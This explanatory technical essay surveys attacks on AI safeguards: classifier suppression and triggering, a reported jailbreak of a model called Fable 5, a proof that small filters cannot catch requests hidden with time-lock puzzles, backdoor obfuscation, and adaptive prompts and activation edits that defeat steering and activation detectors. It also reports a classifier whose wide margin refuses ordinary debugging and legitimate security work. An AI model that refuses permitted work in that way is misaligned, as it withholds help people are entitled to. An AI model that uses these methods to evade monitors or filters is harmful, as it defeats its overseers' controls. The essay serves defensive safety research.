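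McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look the same, for example by having the guarded model write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision. They also suggest running every check on every request, because a faster refusal would show that an early check had caught it. Companies should also avoid releasing close relatives of their classifiers, since attacks developed on those could transfer to the classifiers they use. Users would still know that the system had refused them, so these measures are much less drastic than the hidden safeguard that Anthropic withdrew from Fable 5.

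Anthropic's current practice is closer to the opposite. Its developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that a classifier's refusal usually names the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5 adds that developers can use this label to tell which classifier blocked them. The refusal may arrive before the answer starts or partway through it, and this timing also reveals something about the stage at which the block occurred. This openness is useful because honest developers need to know why a request failed, and the software uses the category to pick a suitable fallback model. But attackers get the same information, and the documentation doesn't offer a way to give it only to honest developers.

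### The safety margin on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it made suppression harder by giving the cybersecurity classifiers a much wider safety margin than on any earlier model. Anthropic says the classifiers should block plainly criminal work such as ransomware, as well as penetration testing and exploit development, which professionals do legitimately but which the company can't yet restrict to people it trusts. It says that, because of the margin, they also block a large part of the lower-risk work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, and sometimes block ordinary debugging.

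An invented example shows how the threshold affects both kinds of attacker. Suppose a classifier blocks any input that scores τ or more. A harmful request scores 0.95, and each disguising edit lowers the score by 0.10. An ordinary request that includes a document from someone else scores 0.10, and each alarming sentence planted in the document adds 0.10. A legitimate question about computer security starts at 0.35.

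| | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits needed to get the harmful request through | 2 | 6 |
| Planted sentences needed to block the ordinary request | 7 | 3 |
| Planted sentences needed to block the security question | 5 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 triples the effort needed to suppress the classifier and cuts the effort needed to trigger it by more than half. People whose legitimate work is close to a forbidden subject become especially easy to block, because their requests already score near the threshold.

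A better classifier can make both attacks harder. If retraining halved the effect of every edit and every planted sentence, at a threshold of 0.4 the attackers would need 12 edits to suppress the classifier and 6 sentences to trigger it on the ordinary request. Real scores don't change in even steps, and nobody has published comparable measurements for Fable 5.

The margin had a noticeable effect even without an attacker. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions.

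It also didn't prevent bypasses for long. Amazon's researchers reported one that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the company got 90 minutes' notice to take its models down. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

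People disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, presented it as a plain failure of the restriction. Anthropic argued that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. In its tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

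If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers very little that they couldn't already get, which is what the margin is for. But Anthropic was judging its own product. It's also unclear how much more the technique could have produced with more work, because the report covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained.

Anthropic's retrained classifier stops the reported technique almost every time, but that result covers only one known attack, and an attacker who adapts to the new classifier may well do better. The classifier also flags more routine coding, so some honest Fable 5 users lost help with ordinary work because of an attack that, by Anthropic's own account, had exposed nothing dangerous.

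By contrast, retraining the biology classifier in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. For the retraining, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with outside experts' advice, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and produced new training data from it. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and "dual-use" research, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

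Fallbacks could have become less frequent because the classifier separates the two kinds of request better or because it lets more through. Anthropic describes both a finer distinction and a boundary that permits more benign requests, which suggests some of each. It gives a number for the drop in fallbacks but only a general assurance about missed attacks, so outsiders can't tell how much harder or easier the classifier has become to suppress.

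### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic doesn't expect its classifiers to stop every jailbreak. Its main argument for them is that most jailbreaks unlock only one specific behavior, while serious harm usually requires a universal jailbreak. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step independently has a 60% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

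The calculation is deliberately rough. Attackers can combine several jailbreaks and retry the steps that failed, so the steps aren't independent. They can also fill gaps from other sources. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where a single working exploit for widely used software could do a lot of damage.

Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks makes some allowance for this. It runs from 0 to 4 and adds up four factors:

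- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily attackers can find it

The reviewers can then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if a narrow jailbreak produces one very dangerous result. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 overall. The Amazon technique would presumably get a 0, based on Anthropic's account of it.

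BPJ is more troubling for the argument, which relies on universal jailbreaks being rare because they are much harder to find than narrow ones. Davies and colleagues optimized a passage against a simple test classifier using a single question, and it also worked on questions about quite different topics. A defender facing an automated search like this can't count on jailbreaks being narrow and has to stop the search itself.

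### Charging for refusals and tracking queries

BPJ's queries cost AISI about a twentieth of a cent each. Anthropic raises that price by billing for refusals that involve biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. At a hypothetical price of one cent per query, the search against Constitutional Classifiers would have cost $6,600 instead of $330. That might deter a hobbyist, but a criminal group or a government could easily pay it.

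Anthropic also doesn't bill for refusals in cybersecurity, where the classifier's wide safety margin produces many false positives and billing would charge a large number of programmers for its mistakes. The wide margin makes the classifier harder to suppress, but the lack of billing makes it cheaper to probe. In the categories that Anthropic does bill, a third party could plant text that triggers a refusal and make the victim pay for it.

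Blocked requests still count toward a user's rate limit, and they leave a record. Davies and colleagues think this record is the best defense against BPJ, and they recommend "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. No single BPJ query looks very different from other blocked requests, but the search needs many inputs close to the boundary, so it sets off the classifier an enormous number of times. On an ordinary account, those flags would probably have led to a ban long before the search finished.

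Monitoring of this kind is itself an input-conditioned defense. Its signal comes from a history of queries instead of a single prompt, and an attacker writes part of that history. An attacker could suppress the signal by dividing the search among many accounts. Spread over 1,000 accounts, 660,000 queries come to 660 each, which a busy security professional might send in a few weeks. A monitor that counts flags per account could miss this, so a monitor would need to link related text sent from different accounts. Davies and colleagues base their recommendation on the number of flags that BPJ produces, but that number doesn't show how well a monitor would work against an attacker who tries to avoid it.

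A monitor can also mistake honest users for attackers. Someone who works on malware or vaccines will set off classifiers regularly, and more often if the safety margin is wide. Anthropic says it is starting to factor "account trust signals" into the safeguards on its Opus 5 models, which could help it tell such users from attackers.

Attacks developed away from the target system leave the least for a monitor to find. The transferred version of STACK ran its search on the researchers' own computers, taking about 15 hours on one high-end chip, and then needed at most 40 queries to the target for each question. Once a search finds a passage that works, using it triggers few or no flags, so the monitor has to catch the attacker during the search.

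## A proof about filters that compute less than the model

BPJ left the harmful request in plain language, so the classifiers it beat had enough information to recognize it. Better training might correct such errors. But a filter also has to use much less computation than the model it guards, or it would add too much expense and delay to every answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, this difference in computation is enough to defeat any filter that screens prompts from outside the model.

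### The theorem

Suppose one program generates innocent prompts like those of ordinary users, and an attacker wants a second program whose prompts look the same but make a model do something harmful. The theorem holds if time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that are quick to lock but slow to open. In that case, for any innocent program whose prompts are varied enough, there is an adversarial program, and a model that obeys it, for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the two programs' prompts apart. The filter has to let both kinds of prompt through or block both, and blocking both would shut out honest users.

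More precisely, let G be the innocent source, M a language model that takes about t steps per token, and S a set of harmful prompts. A security parameter λ sets the size of the puzzles. There is a constant ε between 0 and 1 such that for every such M and every G with enough randomness in its prompts, there exist an adversarial source G′ and a model M′ with these properties:

1. For every harmful prompt m in S, M′ responds to a prompt from G′(m) almost exactly as M would respond to m itself.
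2. On prompts from G, M′ behaves exactly as M does, except with small probability.
3. No filter that runs in o(t^ε) steps, meaning far fewer than t^ε, does noticeably better than guessing at telling G from G′(m).

The small probabilities shrink as λ grows. G′ runs about as fast as G, so the attacker needs little computation. M′ can be somewhat slower than M.

### Messages that take time to open

The cryptographers Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a time-lock puzzle in 1996 that relies on repeated squaring. The person who locks the message multiplies two large prime numbers p and q to get n, and picks a random number r. The key to the message is

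r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r, keeping the remainder after division by n, and doing this t times in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. But someone who knows p and q can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), and get the same key in far fewer steps.

For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77 and the slow route produces 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. For the shortcut, (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the key is 2⁴ = 16.

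The shortcut saves little work here, but it stays short even when t is enormous. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings. He expected it to take around 35 years, but a programmer solved it in 2019.

Nobody has proved that outsiders lack a shortcut. Anyone who could factor n would have one, and a powerful enough quantum computer could do that. Cryptographers have built time-lock puzzles on a different problem that may withstand quantum computers, but the 2025 proof uses repeated squaring, and Ball and colleagues left open whether it would work with any time-lock puzzle. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), states the result for time-lock puzzles in general, with the additional assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.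 Most of cryptography depends on such functions.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on hiding a locked message in the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, which uses random bits. Ball and colleagues designed a way of picking tokens that lets anyone with the finished text and a copy of G recover those bits.

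This is hard because a token can correspond to several values of the random bits. A token with a probability of 3/4, for example, corresponds to three of the four possible values of two random bits. The method carries the remaining uncertainty, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, into the choice of the next token, so that later tokens reveal which value occurred.

The adversarial source G′ generates text in the same way, but it replaces the random bits with a locked harmful request disguised to look random. The resulting prompt could be a harmless question or a request for a poem. A perplexity filter would not flag it, because its wording is as probable as that of any other prompt from G.

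M′ recovers the bits from the prompt, does the long computation needed to solve the puzzle, and answers the hidden request if there is one. Otherwise, it answers the visible prompt as M would. An honest user's prompt also yields bits, but they decode to a random message. Harmful requests make up only a small fraction of the possible messages, so an honest prompt very rarely decodes to one.

The last step is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a fast filter could tell prompts from G′ apart from prompts from G. The two differ only in where the bits came from, so the filter could also tell a disguised puzzle from random bits in less time than it takes to open the puzzle. That would contradict the assumption about time-lock puzzles. The filter fails even if its designer knows G and the whole method of hiding messages, because it doesn't have enough time to open the puzzle.

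The innocent prompts also need enough randomness to hold a puzzle. A source that picks among 1,024 prompts with equal probability provides only 10 bits. At the earlier figure of 3 nats per token for an ordinary request, each token carries about 4.3 bits, so a single 2,048-bit number needs about 470 tokens. The proof requires a prompt to hold roughly two numbers of the puzzle's size plus some other material, so the prompts would be long with a realistic puzzle.

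### Some models, not all models

M′ is a very strange model that searches the random choices behind every prompt for puzzles and comes with a list of the harmful requests it will obey. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, point out that the theorem therefore doesn't show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that there will always be a way past these protections, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

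Ball and colleagues argue that a single bad model is enough for their purpose, because an outside body that imposes a filter without seeing the model's internals needs a filter that works for every model. The theorem rules out such a filter. The result therefore matters most for a regulator that has to rely on filters around a model it doesn't trust. It matters much less to a company that filters prompts to a model it trained itself, since the company has good reason to think its model doesn't contain a puzzle solver.

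They also warn against dismissing contrived flaws. In 2016, thieves stole over $60 million by exploiting a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. This is a fair reason to keep looking for realistic versions of the attack, though it doesn't make M′ itself any more likely to exist.

The attacker and M′ don't need to share a secret, so any user who knows the method could trigger the harmful behavior. If they do share a secret key, or if M′ has a public key, Ball and colleagues can replace the time-lock puzzles with ordinary encryption. No filter that runs in polynomial time, which covers roughly all practical computation, can then detect the hidden requests, even if it computes more than the model. So a larger filter wouldn't protect against a developer who had built in such a back door.

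### How large the gap has to be

The main theorem covers only filters that are far faster than the model. If the model took t = 1 trillion steps and ε were 1/2, the theorem would apply to filters that take well under a million steps, but it doesn't give a value for ε. It doesn't cover a filter that always takes a tenth of the model's steps for any ε below 1, because t/10 eventually exceeds t^ε as t grows.

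Real guard models may well be in that position. Ball and colleagues mention Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters and protects significantly larger models. But a difference in size isn't the same as the gap in the theorem. If nobody can speed up repeated squaring at all, a smaller gap might be enough to hide a message, but they don't prove this.

Marinov and Fitzgerald explain that the limit applies to steps that have to happen one after another, so a filter can't get around it by running many checks in parallel. A guard that reasons at length before giving a verdict does gain sequential steps, but makes the user wait.

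In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) disguised 12 harmful requests so that they took a lot of work to read. Google Gemini, DeepSeek Chat and Grok answered all 12, and Mistral's Le Chat answered 11. A reasoning model used as a guard caught such attacks but took about 70 times as long as fast classifiers. This is good evidence that a gap in computation between filter and model can matter with ordinary models, but the attack has no formal connection to the theorem's construction, and a guard could learn to recognize a particular disguise.

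### Filters as large as the model

The main theorem doesn't rule out a filter that computes as much as the model. Ball and colleagues doubt such a filter would be much use, because a developer could use it in place of the untrusted model and would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

This objection seems hasty. Developers can train a filter only to give verdicts, without also needing it to be helpful. An attacker would also have to find a prompt that gets past the filter and still works on the model. The larger problem is probably that a second model of the same size would roughly double the computation for each request. Equal size wouldn't guarantee safety either, because attackers could still search for prompts that exploit the filter's mistakes.

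A separate proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't depend on the filter being smaller than the model. According to NIST's June 2026 announcement, Vassilev used the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to show that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt, though his proof doesn't include a method for finding a prompt that gets through.

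A filter could rewrite prompts instead of just blocking them, which might destroy the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues show that this also fails if the rewriting is mild enough for a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) to survive. Heavier rewriting might work, but it could change what honest users asked.

If the first stage of a cascade is a small external filter, the gap that matters is between that filter and the model, because the strong classifier never checks what the filter lets through. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' final system instead reads the model's own activations.

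### Filters that read the model's internal state

The theorem is about filters that see only text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes external guards as the best option for someone with black-box access, but "blind to what happens inside the model". A filter with access to the internals could use work the model has already done. Once M′ has solved a puzzle, the harmful request is somewhere in its internal state, and a small probe might find it without doing any squaring.

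However, whoever built M′ could try to scramble its internals. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar game. An attacker starts with a function, receives a randomly chosen input called the trigger, and alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger but almost nowhere else. The defender then gets one input and a complete description of a function, and has to decide whether the function has been altered with that input as its trigger.

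The result depends on which functions the attacker may use. If the attacker may use any circuit of polynomial size, no efficient defender can win reliably under certain cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can obfuscate the change. If the functions are decision trees of polynomial size and the inputs are uniformly random, the defender can win in about the time it takes to run the tree once.

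So a filter with full access can still fail against a model built to evade it. Neural networks are much more complicated than decision trees, but ordinary training isn't designed to obfuscate them. A company's probes on its own model are therefore more likely to work than the worst case suggests, although the theory doesn't establish how much more likely.

### Checks on the output

Ball and colleagues prove that, for some model and some measure of harm, no efficient output filter works, even one that runs longer than the model. Such a filter receives both the prompt and the answer, but it cannot distinguish the model's harmful answers from harmless ones.

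This result relies on the strong assumption that neither the model nor the filter can compute the measure of harm when the answer appears. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, note that if the measure were computable, it would itself be a filter. They also explain that the proof works by giving the altered model a covert channel. The model hides a secret message in its answer, and the altered measure counts the answer as harmful because of that message.

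The theorem therefore has little relevance to a classifier that looks for readable weapons instructions, since an expert can recognize these from the text. It is more relevant to answers whose harm shows only later, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem also applies if a model hides its answer inside innocent text and the user is willing to use more computation to recover it than the filter can.

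## Steering whose strength depends on the prompt

A defense that reads a model's internal state can also change it. Activation steering pushes the model toward refusing a suspicious prompt instead of blocking the prompt, and newer methods calculate from each prompt how hard to push. Attackers can exploit this calculation the same way they exploit a filter, because text that lowers the calculated risk also lowers the protection. A constant push removes this weakness, but it affects every user and can still be too weak to stop an attack.

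### Adding a vector to a hidden state

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*, which represents what the model has computed about the text so far. In one version of Meta's Llama 2, the list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat this list as a vector h, and many behaviors seem to correspond to directions in the vector space. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction could switch a chat model's refusals on or off.

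Fixed steering adds the same vector to the hidden state every time:

h' = h + λd.

Here d is the direction and λ is the strength. The usual way to find d is to run the model on examples with and without the desired behavior and subtract the averages:

d = (mean of h with the behavior) − (mean of h without it).

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) on prompts the model refuses and (1, 1) on prompts it answers. Then d = (2, 0), and steering with λ = 1.5 turns a hidden state of (1, 2) into (4, 2). Steering raises the first number, which separates refusals from answers, and leaves the second unchanged.

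If the steering strength λ is constant, a vector for refusal also pushes the model to refuse requests for recipes and homework help. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) found in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* that this kind of steering increased refusals of both harmless and harmful prompts. They and others therefore made λ depend on the prompt.

### Three rules for setting the strength

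Lee and colleagues' method, CAST, has an on-off switch. It uses one vector, v, to cause refusal and another, c, to recognize harmful prompts:

h' = h + f(s)·α·v, where f(s) = 1 if s > θ, and 0 otherwise.

The signal s is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, which equals |h·c| / (|h|·|c|). It measures how closely h lines up with c, regardless of the length of either. In practice, CAST also applies a small nonlinear adjustment, and at some layers it steers when s is below θ instead of above it. Lee and colleagues derived c from the model's hidden states on 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one. Once the condition is met, CAST keeps adding v for the rest of the answer.

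On a small Qwen 1.5 model, CAST raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts from 45.8% to 90.7%, and for harmless prompts only from 0% to 2.2%. On Hermes 2 Pro, which had rarely refused anything, the rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. The harmful prompts were mostly plain requests, so the results show that the switch separates harmful from harmless prompts well in ordinary traffic, but they don't show that it withstands disguised requests.

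AdaSteer, which Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AdaSteer*, varies the strength continuously and steers along two directions at once:

h' = h + λ_r·v_r + λ_c·v_c,

λ_r = w_r·p_r + b_r, and λ_c = w_c·p_c + b_c.

The vector v_r steers the model toward refusing, and v_c steers it toward complying. The position p_r is how far the prompt's hidden state lies toward refusal, and p_c is how far it lies toward harmlessness. Both are measured from the average hidden state of harmful prompts that the model answers. Zhao and colleagues fitted the weights w and offsets b by recording how much steering different prompts needed before the model changed its response.

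The AdaSteer paper found that the further a jailbreak had moved the model away from refusing, the more steering it took to restore the refusal. AdaSteer therefore steers more strongly against such attacks, which partly cancels what the attacker gained. But it also uses a second direction to push the model toward answering requests that look harmless. An attacker who can make a harmful request look harmless along that direction can use this push to get an answer.

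Zhao and colleagues found that, across seven kinds of jailbreak, AdaSteer raised the average share of attacks that failed from 41% to 92% on Qwen2.5 and from 30% to 86% on Gemma 2. With AdaSteer, Gemma 2 also answered more of the harmless prompts that look alarming (92.8%, up from 86.3%), but Qwen2.5 answered fewer (91.1%, down from 95.0%), so the method doesn't always reduce false refusals.

CAST did poorly on the same tests, even though none of the attackers needed to know it was in use. It stopped 42% of the attacks on Qwen2.5 and 34% on Gemma 2, barely better than no defense, and on all three models tested it stopped none of the attacks that wrote the request in a cipher. Zhao and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, so they may not have tuned it as well as their own. Still, a condition vector learned from plainly worded requests could easily fail to recognize the same requests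 in a cipher.

The third rule comes from Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, and protects models that accept images as well as text. A small classifier reads the hidden states and estimates the probability p that the input is malicious. The steering coefficient is

α = α₀·(2p − 1),

where α₀ is the maximum strength. At p = 0.9 the coefficient is 0.8·α₀, and at p = 0.5 it is zero. Below 0.5 it becomes negative, so SafeSteer steers the model *away* from the safe direction, which is meant to make answers to harmless questions more informative. SafeSteer also adds a cautious opening to the model's response when p is above 0.5 and leaves it out when p is below. The strength of the vector changes smoothly at that point, but the opening switches on or off all at once.

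SafeSteer builds a separate vector for each input by measuring how a short safety reminder would change the hidden state, then filtering out what looks like noise. It reduced the average attack success rate across eight kinds of harmful input from 62.8% to 5.9% on LLaVA and from 24.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2.5-VL. Performance on harmless tasks stayed the same or improved by one or two percent. Each kind of input had only 40 examples, so a difference of one or two successes means little.

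The negative coefficient makes suppression more damaging than it is for CAST. An attacker who gets past CAST's switch still faces the original model, with whatever safety training it has, but one who gets SafeSteer's classifier to rate an input as very safe may face a model that the defense itself has made less cautious. This rarely happened with the attacks Zeng and colleagues tried, but an attacker who included p in the search would have a reason to push it as low as possible.

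Conditional steering doesn't reliably stop more harmful requests than a constant vector does. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.1 with 1,400 harmful prompts. The model responded safely to 72.4% of them without steering, 87.1% with a constant vector, 79.4% with AdaSteer and 69.1% with CAST. On Qwen3-8B, with prompts that each combined several kinds of harm, CAST and AdaSteer both reached about 85%, compared with 83.3% without steering and 81.7% with a constant vector. The main argument for conditional steering is that it spares harmless prompts, since its protection against harmful ones varies a lot between models.

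### What happens near the threshold

A toy example shows why an on-off switch is attractive to attackers. Suppose a gate adds steering of strength 8 whenever a risk score passes 0.5. An attack scores 0.62, and the attacker rewords it until it scores 0.49. Someone else's harmless text scores 0.45, and a third party plants a few alarming words in it that raise the score to 0.52. The table compares the gate with a constant strength of 4 and with a gradual rule that raises the strength linearly from 0 at a score of 0.3 to 8 at 0.7.

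| Input | Risk score | Gate | Gradual rule | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack as first written | 0.62 | 8 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Attack after rewording | 0.49 | 0 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Harmless text | 0.45 | 0 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Harmless text with planted words | 0.52 | 8 | 4.4 | 4 |

With the gate, changing the score by 0.13 removes all the protection, and changing it by 0.07 applies full steering to a harmless prompt. Steering at a constant strength avoids both jumps. The gradual rule does too, but only by applying some steering to harmless text that the gate would not steer. Under this rule, an attacker who can lower the score to 0.3 still escapes steering entirely.

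An attack that the gate stops can still succeed against constant steering. Suppose the model refuses when its hidden state reaches 10 along the refusal direction, and the attack leaves it at 5. The gate raises this to 13 and the model refuses, at least until the attacker rewords the prompt. The constant push raises it only to 9, so the attack succeeds without any rewording.

In this simplified picture, a constant push of 4 has the same effect as lowering the model's own threshold for refusal from 10 to 6. The attacker can't reduce the push but can still write a prompt that moves the hidden state further from refusal. With a gate, the attacker can either do that or lower the risk score, so the defense will usually be only as hard to beat as the easier of the two.

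The gate's weakness also depends on how hard it is for an attacker to lower the score from 0.62 to 0.49. If any rewording that does this also ruins the request, the jump at 0.5 hardly matters.

### Prompts optimized against activation detectors

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to move such a score by attacking four detectors that flag jailbreaks from a model's internal signals. None of them steers the model, but their signals resemble the ones that steering gates use. HiddenDetect, for example, flags a prompt if the cosine similarity between the hidden state and a stored refusal direction passes a threshold, which is very close to CAST's condition.

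The attacker had white-box access to both the model and the detector but could only change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues adapted GCG, which searches for the kind of suffixes that perplexity filters were built to catch. Jain and colleagues had added a perplexity penalty to GCG, and Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a penalty for alerting the detector. For HiddenDetect, this was the sum of the cosine similarities at the layers it monitors. A penalty weight of 0.1 or less was enough.

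Each detector was set to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. HiddenDetect caught 83% of ordinary GCG attacks. Against the adapted ones, it caught 4% on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. The other three detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the adapted attacks on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. Averaged across the four detectors, the adapted attacks both jailbroke the model and escaped detection 60% of the time on Llama 2 and 88% of the time on Vicuna.

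Jain and colleagues' version of the search had mostly failed against a windowed perplexity filter. The results probably differ because requiring fluent text tightly constrains a search that swaps tokens, while a hidden state has thousands of dimensions and a detector checks only some of them. One of the four, SaP, marks off a safe region with several flat boundaries, and Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker who stayed inside all of them still had plenty of freedom.

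These results suggest that an attacker with the model's weights could easily suppress CAST's switch. They are less informative about AdaSteer, where the attacker has to overcome steering that gets stronger as the prompt moves away from refusal, which is harder than staying below a threshold.

The same paper tests false positives with "pseudo-malicious" prompts, which are harmless but contain alarming words, such as a question about a cake in the shape of a bomb. On these prompts, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 32% for HSF, a small classifier that reads the last layer, and from 4% to 55% for SelfDefend, which uses a separate language model to judge the prompt. But it rose only from 5% to 6% for HiddenDetect and fell slightly for SaP. So some detectors are too sensitive to alarming words, but reading activations doesn't by itself cause this.

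Those prompts came from an existing collection for measuring excessive refusals and weren't written to trigger the detectors. A deliberate attacker could presumably trigger them more often, and the search that lowered the signal could also raise it. Raising it should be easier, because text planted to trigger a gate doesn't also have to jailbreak the model. Retraining on pseudo-malicious prompts helped somewhat. SelfDefend's false positives fell to 26% with no loss of detection, but HSF's fell only to 27%, and its detection rate for ordinary attacks dropped from 38% to 23%.

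Zhang and colleagues' own detector, MTK, did much better under attack. It keeps a reference set of prompts and tracks how close a new prompt stays to the harmless ones from the model's first layer to its last. Under the best adaptive attack they designed, MTK still had a true-positive rate of 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. MTK ranks neighbors, and a rank doesn't change smoothly, so the attack had to optimize a smooth substitute. Part of MTK's advantage could therefore be that it is hard to attack with this particular method. Many defenses that survived their developers' own tests failed when Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

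### Attackers who edit activations

All of these attackers wrote prompts, even those who knew everything about the model. A much more powerful attacker runs the model on their own hardware and edits its hidden states. "White-box access" can mean either knowing everything about the model or being able to edit its hidden states, so a result about one kind of attacker may not apply to the other.

*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2026) describes an attack that defeated AdaSteer. It assumes the more powerful kind of attacker, who can change the output of any part of the model as it runs. The attack trains linear probes to distinguish the hidden states that lead to refusals from those that lead to answers, then pushes the model's hidden states across to the answering side. It improves the probes by steering the model, judging the resulting answers,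 and training on those cases too. Against 12 models specially trained to resist jailbreaks, the attack raised the average harmfulness score from 6% to 70%.

The new attack, tested on AdaSteer at a reviewer's request, broke it on all three models. Three automatic judges gave the answers average harmfulness scores of 0.77 on Llama 3.1, 0.72 on Qwen2.5 and 0.58 on Gemma 2, on a scale from 0 to 1. An older steering attack did about as well on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, so AdaSteer's failure on those two models didn't depend on the new method.

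This matters for anyone who publishes a model's weights and hopes steering will keep it safe, but it matters little for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. The result doesn't favor static steering over conditional steering, because an attacker who can edit hidden states could also delete AdaSteer's code or, if the defense used a constant vector, subtract that vector.

It also isn't evidence that a prompt could do the same. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt can produce exactly. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and each produces particular points in a continuous space, so a random shift has probability zero of moving one of those points exactly onto another. The harder part of the proof shows that this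 still holds when the steering vector comes from the model itself, as a difference of means does.

They also looked for such prompts in small models. For each steered state, they searched the model's whole vocabulary for the tokens that came closest. No token matched, and the nearest ones usually spelled out the original prompt, to which the model responded normally. In another test, they put up to 64 examples of harmful answers before a request. This got past the refusals, but the model's hidden states moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

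An attack's success can depend heavily on the attacker's type of access. Against one hardened version of Llama 3, a simple attack that controls the first word of the answer never succeeded, while steering succeeded 91% of the time. Against the ordinary version, the first-word attack succeeded 93% of the time and steering 99%.

The theorem constrains prompt-only attackers less than it may seem to, because they don't need to reproduce a steered state exactly. They need a state that produces a harmful answer and, if there is a gate, scores on the right side of its threshold. A whole region of states may satisfy both conditions. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of states that only come close to a steered one, and they say explicitly that other jailbreaks may succeed by a different route. Zhang and colleagues' optimized prompts succeeded this way against activation detectors.

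Images make near matches easier, because an attacker can adjust pixels much more finely than tokens. Chen and colleagues optimized images so that two models' hidden states would resemble the steered ones. They then combined the images with 200 harmful requests they hadn't used in the optimization. On both models, the images worked about as well as editing the hidden states. The attacker still needed access to the model's internals to create the images, but could then submit the images as ordinary input. This is a concern for defenses like SafeSteer, whose classifier uses hidden states that an image can influence, but Chen and colleagues didn't test an attack on SafeSteer.

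### A constant vector against graded attackers

If the weakness of a gate is that attackers can influence its decision, an obvious response is to steer all the time. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, does this to protect AI agents from prompt injection. CounterSteer looks for a direction that represents treating a piece of text as an instruction, and subtracts it from the hidden state of every token that a tool returns, such as the text of an email or a web page:

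h' = |h| · (h − kd) / |h − kd|.

The strength k is constant, and the rest of the formula restores h to its original length, so the edit only rotates the hidden state. CounterSteer doesn't apply the edit to the user's own messages. Whether it applies the edit depends on where a text came from, not on what the text contains, so the author of a malicious page can't switch the edit off.

To find d, Russinovich compared pairs of cases that differ only in whether the model follows an embedded instruction. A candidate direction had to reduce obedience when subtracted and, where this was measurable, increase it when added. Two directions that cleanly separated attacks from other text did not steer the model, so a direction that detects injections doesn't necessarily control whether the model follows them.

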